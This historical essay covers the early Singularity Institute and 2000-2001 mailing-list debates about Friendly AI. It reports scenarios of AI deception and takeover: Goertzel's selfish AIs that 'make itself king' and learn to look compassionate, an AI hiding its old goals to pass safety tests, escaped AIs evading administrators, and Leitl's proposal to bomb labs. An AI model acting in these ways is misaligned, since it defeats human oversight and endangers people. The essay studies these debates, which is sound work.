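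Yudkowsky later described his change of mind in a series of blog posts, including *My Naturalistic Awakening* (September 2008). LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the events in the series to roughly 2000 to 2003, with the final "catastrophic enlightenment" in 2003. Timelines gives the same years for his realization that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

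The start of that period matches the emails well. In 1998 he relied on superintelligent beings to be moral, and by September 2000 he was preparing for the possibility that they would not be. One post is titled "Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth", which fairly describes someone who keeps an old belief as one of two possibilities while planning for the other.

The end of the period, 2003, fits less well. Yudkowsky stated the main danger plainly in his "spare parts" message of 7 September 2000, about three years earlier, and by that November he thought he had already got over the mistake. The later date more probably marks when he gave up hope that an AI might find the true morality for itself. Some of that hope remains in *Creating Friendly AI*, where a "truly perfect" Friendly AI does the friendly thing even if all its programmers are wrong about what that is.

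### The mission since then

By 2005 the institute's stated goal had changed to developing a theory of Friendly AI first and then implementing it as software, according to the 2005 Wikipedia article. From 2007, according to Timelines, the institute stated its purpose on its tax returns as developing "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" and fostering a research community. In 2010 it added the aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology.

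The stated mission changed more substantially in 2013, the year the institute became MIRI. The purpose was now to ensure that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact", whoever created it. Building such an intelligence had dropped to the last of four activities, which the institute would do "as necessary".

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had turned to policy and public communication in 2023. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could secure them against misuse. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI now recommends something close to both regulation and "relinquishment" (giving the technology up), although Yudkowsky had put a minus sign beside each in the contents list of *Creating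 Friendly AI*.

Yudkowsky expected programmers to design a seed AI, a mind that could read and rewrite its own code. The systems that worry MIRI are not seed AIs in this original sense. Today's leading models are neural networks, which learn from data and whose workings no programmer wrote. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an Alignment Forum article, treats self-improvement as harder for neural networks than for an architecture designed for it.

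Even so, the first stage of the forecast, a smart coding aid, has arrived. An essay in Scientific American argues that the important question about superintelligence is whether a system can reliably redesign and upgrade itself. It says the leap to superhuman performance could be shorter than people imagine once models can reason flexibly and apply their skills to their own code, data and training. It also notes that some researchers disagree.

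## How list members reacted, September 2000 to April 2001

Most of the institute's first critics wished it well. On the Extropians list, a thread that began by congratulating Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins had become a long argument by 6 September about why an AI would want to be friendly. Members also argued about the institute's purpose, its dangers and its secrecy. Little survives from SL4 that autumn beyond Ben Goertzel's forwarded message.

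### Research or a belief system

The argument about purpose began with a joke on the Extropians list. John Smart, who ran a website called Singularity Watch, had asked for a vote on whether Singularitarians should call themselves "Singularians". John Grigg suggested "Eliezerarians". On 2 September Yudkowsky told Grigg to wash his mouth out with soap, wrote "This is not a cult", and said he had no authority over any other Singularitarian. Damien Broderick, an Australian science-fiction writer, preferred "Vernans", after Vernor Vinge. Yudkowsky answered that the Singularity mattered as a physical event, and that nobody cared what he or Vinge thought unless it happened to be right.

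The next day Natasha Vita-More, an artist and prominent Extropian, raised the matter seriously. She asked whether the institute meant to study the Singularity and find ways to deal with the growth of machine intelligence, or to "exercise a belief system". She feared that a belief system would shrink what could become an enormous field of study.

Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." He said that rational analysis is for choosing a course of action, not for impressing people with how uncertain one pretends to be. He wrote that the institute's course was "known to be significantly more promising" than any other.

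This told Vita-More what the institute would do, but it did not address her worry, since people can build things based on untested beliefs. He had marked large parts of his own plan obsolete two days earlier, which made "known" a strong word for him to use but also made him look less like someone who held a creed.

Brian Atkins said that Smart's website was handling the "other stuff", meaning publicity, Singularity studies and eventually conferences. Vita-More and Yudkowsky have recently debated AI again, this time online. Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, which reports the debate, describes Yudkowsky as a former evangelist for superintelligence who radically changed his mind.

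In *The Extropian Creed*, an essay written the same month, Goertzel (2000) described the whole Extropian movement as a belief system. He compared it to religion and Marxism because it offered a simple, optimistic picture of the world and avoided the ambiguities of human life. His main example was his friend Sasha Chislenko, a computer scientist, but he warned against judging all Extropians by Chislenko. He called Yudkowsky one of the more interesting young Extropians and wrote that discussions on the Singularitarian list had led to the institute.

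Later in September, Samantha Atkins advised Yudkowsky on the Extropians list to learn to motivate people. One practical reason, she said, was that he needed enough people to understand the project to keep him from "getting lynched or shut down". Yudkowsky replied that a cynic would say talking to more people made both more likely. His example was Foresight, which had tried to be nice to everyone and, he said, was now being "screwed over" by the government's nanotechnology initiative. The example is weak because Foresight might have fared no better if it had been secretive.

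### Eugene Leitl's threat

Eugene Leitl, who posted to the Extropians list from a Munich university address, was its most alarmed critic of AI, though he doubted that Yudkowsky's method would work. On 6 September he joked that a programmer who typed "make SI" would get an error message. The route he could see to robust AI was to copy biology, either by reproducing the brain's development or by breeding programs.

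To evolve a program, a programmer generates many variants, keeps the ones that score best, varies those and repeats. Nobody writes the resulting program's goals, so it may have any goals that helped it score well. Leitl (2000) considered such an AI extremely unlikely to be friendly, and thought Yudkowsky was probably avoiding the method for that reason. On 28 September Leitl told the list that he knew of no way to keep AIs friendly. He thought the only thing that might work was not to build evolved AI until the technology for uploading people was mature.

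The next day Leitl went much further, saying that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if the threat was convincing (quoted in Yudkowsky, 2000, *Eugene's nuclear threat*). He thought this should be standard procedure against anything that might end the world.

He defended the idea by arguing that if he was wrong, some researchers who would not listen would be dead, whereas if they were wrong, whole planets of people would die across millions of light years. He counted aliens as people too.

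Yudkowsky objected that only the Earth was at stake, because if such a disaster could spread beyond its own planet, another civilization's mistake would already have killed everyone here. Leitl answered that one might be on its way, travelling too fast for anyone to see it coming. His argument did not depend on other civilizations, however, because he wrote that the Earth alone was "about 6 billion eggs" in one basket.

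He gave no probability of disaster, but his comparison implies a minimum. A strike that kills 100 people and is certain to prevent the disaster saves lives on average if the chance of disaster is above 100 in 6 billion, or one in 60 million. If the bomb also kills 100,000 people nearby, the chance has to be above about one in 60,000.

Almost any suspicion would pass such a test, provided the strike reduced the danger. Suppose a project has one chance in a thousand of killing everyone. If another team builds the same AI a year later, the strike has only delayed the danger by a year. If the strike also raises the chance of a nuclear war that kills everyone by two in a thousand, it has increased the overall risk.

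Yudkowsky's best reply used the same comparison. He wrote that if Leitl made a mistake, "grey goo" would wipe out the planet. Grey goo is runaway nanotechnology that copies itself and consumes everything, and Yudkowsky wanted AI to arrive first partly to prevent it. By this argument, six billion lives were at risk on both sides of the comparison. Leitl replied that he would also bomb credible developers of grey goo, which would help only if he could find them all.

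Yudkowsky also called the plan murder. He argued that Leitl's rule would allow anyone to kill people who worked on a technology they distrusted, and would allow Yudkowsky to kill Leitl for slowing down AI in favour of nanotechnology. Leitl accepted that the rule might apply to himself. He said it covered only threats to the whole world, not genetically modified crops, and that whoever decided had to be "really sure", get several other opinions and not rush.

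These conditions do not remove the problem, because many people would apply the rule. If 100 groups each have a one percent chance of condemning a harmless laboratory, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group bombs it is about 63 percent.

### Whom to trust

Yudkowsky himself proposed trusting the engineers. He argued that laws and voting suit repeated dealings, but one group would create one mind, once, and politics or force could only lower the chance of a good outcome. He said he would trust Eric Drexler or list members such as Dan Fabulich. Fifty-three minutes later he sent a correction, writing that good intentions also required competence and that he was not "screamingly enthusiastic" about the competence of whoever built the first AI. He said all he could do was write up what he knew about Friendly AI and try to be first.

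Samantha Atkins disagreed with both men. She opposed nuclear threats, but she expected many teams to try, and asked why a team with "white hats" should succeed before one with black or grey hats. She also doubted that only one AI would matter.

Her question is hard for Yudkowsky to answer, because trying to be first helps only if he wins. It is also hard for Leitl, who would have to keep finding and bombing teams. Being good at building an AI also doesn't make someone a good judge of whether to switch it on, when everyone else shares the risk. MIRI now calls for an international halt, which governments would have to enforce, so it has abandoned Yudkowsky's position that coercion only makes matters worse.

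In a later exchange with Samantha Atkins, Leitl proposed culling the most dangerous lines of research by force, for a limited period while humanity was vulnerable, rather than giving up whole technologies. Atkins replied on 5 October that nobody could say when that period would end, and that culling without public support was itself dangerous. Leitl also suggested, calling himself "truly evil" for it, a screening programme to find brilliant but disturbed people and lock them up. She answered that sane people also make catastrophic decisions, and that open research would help others notice danger early. They agreed that enhancing humans would be safer than building a separate superintelligence.

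### Finney's list

On 2 October Hal Finney set out for the Extropians what Leitl was assuming about an evolved, self-improving AI. Finney listed five assumptions:

- The method produces an AI at all.
- The AI does not get stuck while improving itself.
- It wants to wipe out humans.
- It succeeds.
- This is a bad thing.

Finney thought the AI might well get stuck, because smarter minds are more complex, and their complexity could grow faster than their ability to understand it. He also thought the AI might find people useful, or fail to defeat them, since "Super-intelligence is not omnipotence."

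Leitl's arithmetic holds even if each of the first four assumptions has only a one in ten chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance of disaster would then be one in 10,000, still far above one in 60 million. But the condition that the person who orders a strike must be really sure could not be met, because nobody in 2000 could be sure of all five assumptions.

J. R. Molloy, another Extropian, went through the list point by point and recommended experiments over assumptions. Molloy thought it made no sense for a smarter brain to have more trouble improving itself, since it would also be better at working out how. This overlooks Finney's point that a smarter brain is also harder to understand.

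The fifth assumption caused the sharpest disagreement. Finney suggested that replacing humanity with a far more intelligent and conscious form of life "may not be entirely evil", and noted that people justify killing simpler creatures whenever they eat. He did not say humanity should be replaced. Hans Moravec, a roboticist and Extropian hero, had gone further in a 1993 interview that Goertzel recounts in his essay. He said it did not matter what people do, because they would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket".

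Samantha Atkins called ending humanity instead of transforming it "as bad as it gets". She asked Finney what standard of good he was using, which he had not stated. She also asked how anyone could step completely outside humanity to make such a judgement. Her second objection is too strong, because people can value other minds without leaving their own point of view, as her own example of vegans who refuse to eat animals shows.

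### What the institute promised

James Rogers told the Extropians on 2 October that most plans for AI were "grossly negligent" about deployment. He wanted military-style contingency plans, and hard limits on the AI's resources until those plans were ready. He thought a limited AI would still be useful enough to pay for moving people off the planet before anyone removed the limits.

Brian Atkins replied that people were unlikely to get into space within twenty years, and that no "Turing Police" would track down everyone else's AIs. He said SIAI planned no such careless deployment. But Rogers also proposed limits developers could put on their own AI, and Atkins did not say whether SIAI would use them.

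In the same thread, Finney expected progress to be slow enough for a public debate, and he thought a worried society might well create Turing Police. Brian Atkins asked whether the government would watch every line of code that every hacker typed. This is a good objection to policing people with home computers, but a weaker one to policing a project that needs supercomputers, which Yudkowsky had expected to rent for his final run.

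Yudkowsky described the institute's safeguards to Leitl on the Extropians list that day. He wrote that before "the Big One", the programmers would watch how the AI's goals behaved and whether it twisted their suggestions. The AI would have to give friendly answers in ambiguous cases and stay friendly through at least one change of philosophy or design that it made without help. If it became more altruistic than its programmers, and wiser about altruism, he asked, "then why not go for it?"

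These tests are sensible for an honest AI, but one that was secretly protecting its old goals could pass all of them. Only days earlier, Yudkowsky had asked the list how programmers could tell if an AI was doing this.

Brian Atkins offered Leitl a different assurance, that SIAI had "no plans at this point" to use evolutionary programming, so it should be the least of Leitl's worries. Leitl was glad to hear it, but warned on 4 October that evolution might come in "via the back door" once code was rewriting code. The warning is fair, because a seed AI that tries changes to itself and keeps whatever scores well is acting much as a breeder of programs does, unless it understands why each change works. Leitl also asked the institute to keep its AI offline.

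Even so, he did not think SIAI was "a considerable threat", partly because it had few resources and worked on what he called brittle AI. He was more afraid of military research, people who might release evolving programs on the Internet, and Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who used evolutionary methods.

Leitl was interested in molecular circuitry, computer hardware built from molecules, and Yudkowsky asked whether Leitl hadn't just said that such laboratories should be nuked. On 4 October Leitl wrote that he was not to be held responsible if irresponsible people misused the hardware. When Yudkowsky quoted this back at him, Leitl answered, "He has entrapped me, your Honour." He pointed out that genetic engineering can produce both medicines and biological weapons, and said that the hardware was needed for uploading, although it would also suit a superhuman AI. His defence was reasonable,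 but someone who feared AI as much as he did could have used his rule to justify bombing him.

He proposed that they agree to disagree, and hoped both of them were wrong. But he told Brian Atkins that the debate's logic had driven him to a position he "formerly wouldn't dream to hold".

In his last known message in the thread, on 5 October, Leitl wrote to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that people could benefit from helping AIs if they came to care about them. Leitl thought that slowly growing AIs would have reason to return the kindness, but that people would be just "reabsorbable scaffold" to fast-growing ones. He recommended caution until someone knew which kind to expect.

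### Other AI builders

Goertzel was building an AI called Webmind, which he meant to run across the Internet. On 1 October somebody on SL4 asked him about runaway AI and about "evil or simply shortsighted" uses of AI, especially if it became open source. He answered that he had no big concerns about AI turning evil from its own motives, but did worry about evil people using it. He argued that Internet AIs would not develop among predators and prey, and would succeed by being useful to people.

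Goertzel attached a less reassuring excerpt from his forthcoming book, *Creating Internet Intelligence*. He wrote that a programmer could make a Webmind compassionate by having its happiness rise when others were happy. But a single selfish Webmind in a compassionate community could "make itself king", and its success would encourage others to introduce more. Goertzel saw no way to keep selfish programs off a network that nobody owned, so the compassionate ones would have to shun them. The selfish ones would then learn to look compassionate, without anyone having to intend the deception.

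Brian Atkins forwarded all this to the Extropians list to show Leitl that SIAI was not the only project to worry about. Molloy thought Atkins had written Goertzel's words and congratulated him on "getting realistic". Atkins replied that he had not written them.

Leitl's concerns were "exactly the other way round". He told the Extropians that people could not misuse a superhuman AI because "You can't use a god." He also thought Goertzel was wrong about the environment AIs would live in. Leitl expected system administrators to hunt AIs that lived on the Internet, so that only the stealthy and cunning would survive. But he was describing a program that had already escaped, while Goertzel was thinking of one that worked for customers.

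Yudkowsky disagreed with Goertzel mainly about how quickly an AI's intelligence would increase. On 24 October he told the Extropians that he and Goertzel had exchanged comments about Friendly AI on SL4, and that Goertzel had read version 2.2 of CaTAI. They had put off a fuller discussion until each could read more of the other's work. Goertzel imagined a Friendly AI whose intelligence increased slowly within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one.

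The fallback is a good argument because Goertzel could accept it while still thinking a rapid rise unlikely. But if extra safeguards add a year and the rise turns out to be slow, a less careful company may take the market in the meantime.

Broderick told the Extropians he doubted that mainstream AI researchers would care about Friendly AI. They would think it premature, like designing a horse and buggy with a windshield fit for breaking the sound barrier, though he said this was not his own view. Yudkowsky answered on 25 October, "The day they build a self-improving horse and buggy..." Yudkowsky was right that the comparison fails for a system that improves itself, but Broderick had predicted what researchers would think, and most of them were not trying to build such a system.

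### Whether to publish the design

On 5 October, after Yudkowsky had dropped the open-source plan, Samantha Atkins warned the Extropians against building a superintelligence "in the basement" and springing it on the world. She expected this to cause the greatest possible fear and the greatest chance of a very bad outcome. She wrote that software would have to become more self-organizing anyway, and that the result was far less likely to be deadly if people and programs built up trust along the way. Her argument depends on slow progress, because there would be little time to build trust if an AI went from coding aid to superintelligence in a few weeks.

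In April 2001, Adrian Tymes argued for openness in an Extropians thread about "Making HAL Your Pal", an article that had brought the institute some publicity. Tymes, who had built complex systems himself, urged Yudkowsky to publish notes detailed enough for somebody else to build the AI. He wrote that one person working alone would never finish. He added that keeping a design in one's head makes it easy to believe it is better organized than it is, and that even incomplete notes show what is missing.

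As an example, Tymes said he had once posted a calculator for plasma engines to the list and only then noticed errors in it. He admitted that nobody else had found them, or at least nobody had told him. The example therefore shows the value of writing a design out, which Yudkowsky could have done privately, more than the value of having many readers.

Tymes also thought the institute had to act fast, because people who could help might get in touch within days. He saw a chance, a few percent at best, that how the institute handled them would determine whether the Singularity came around 2005 to 2010 with Friendly AI or in 2030 or later with unfriendly AI. But he did not account for the help that detailed plans would also give a team that did not care about friendliness.

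No reply from Yudkowsky or Brian Atkins has been found. On 19 April, Arctic Fox referred Tymes to SL4's discussions of open-source AI, and wrote that members there had also been discussing the public's reaction to the Singularity and how the institute should handle the media.
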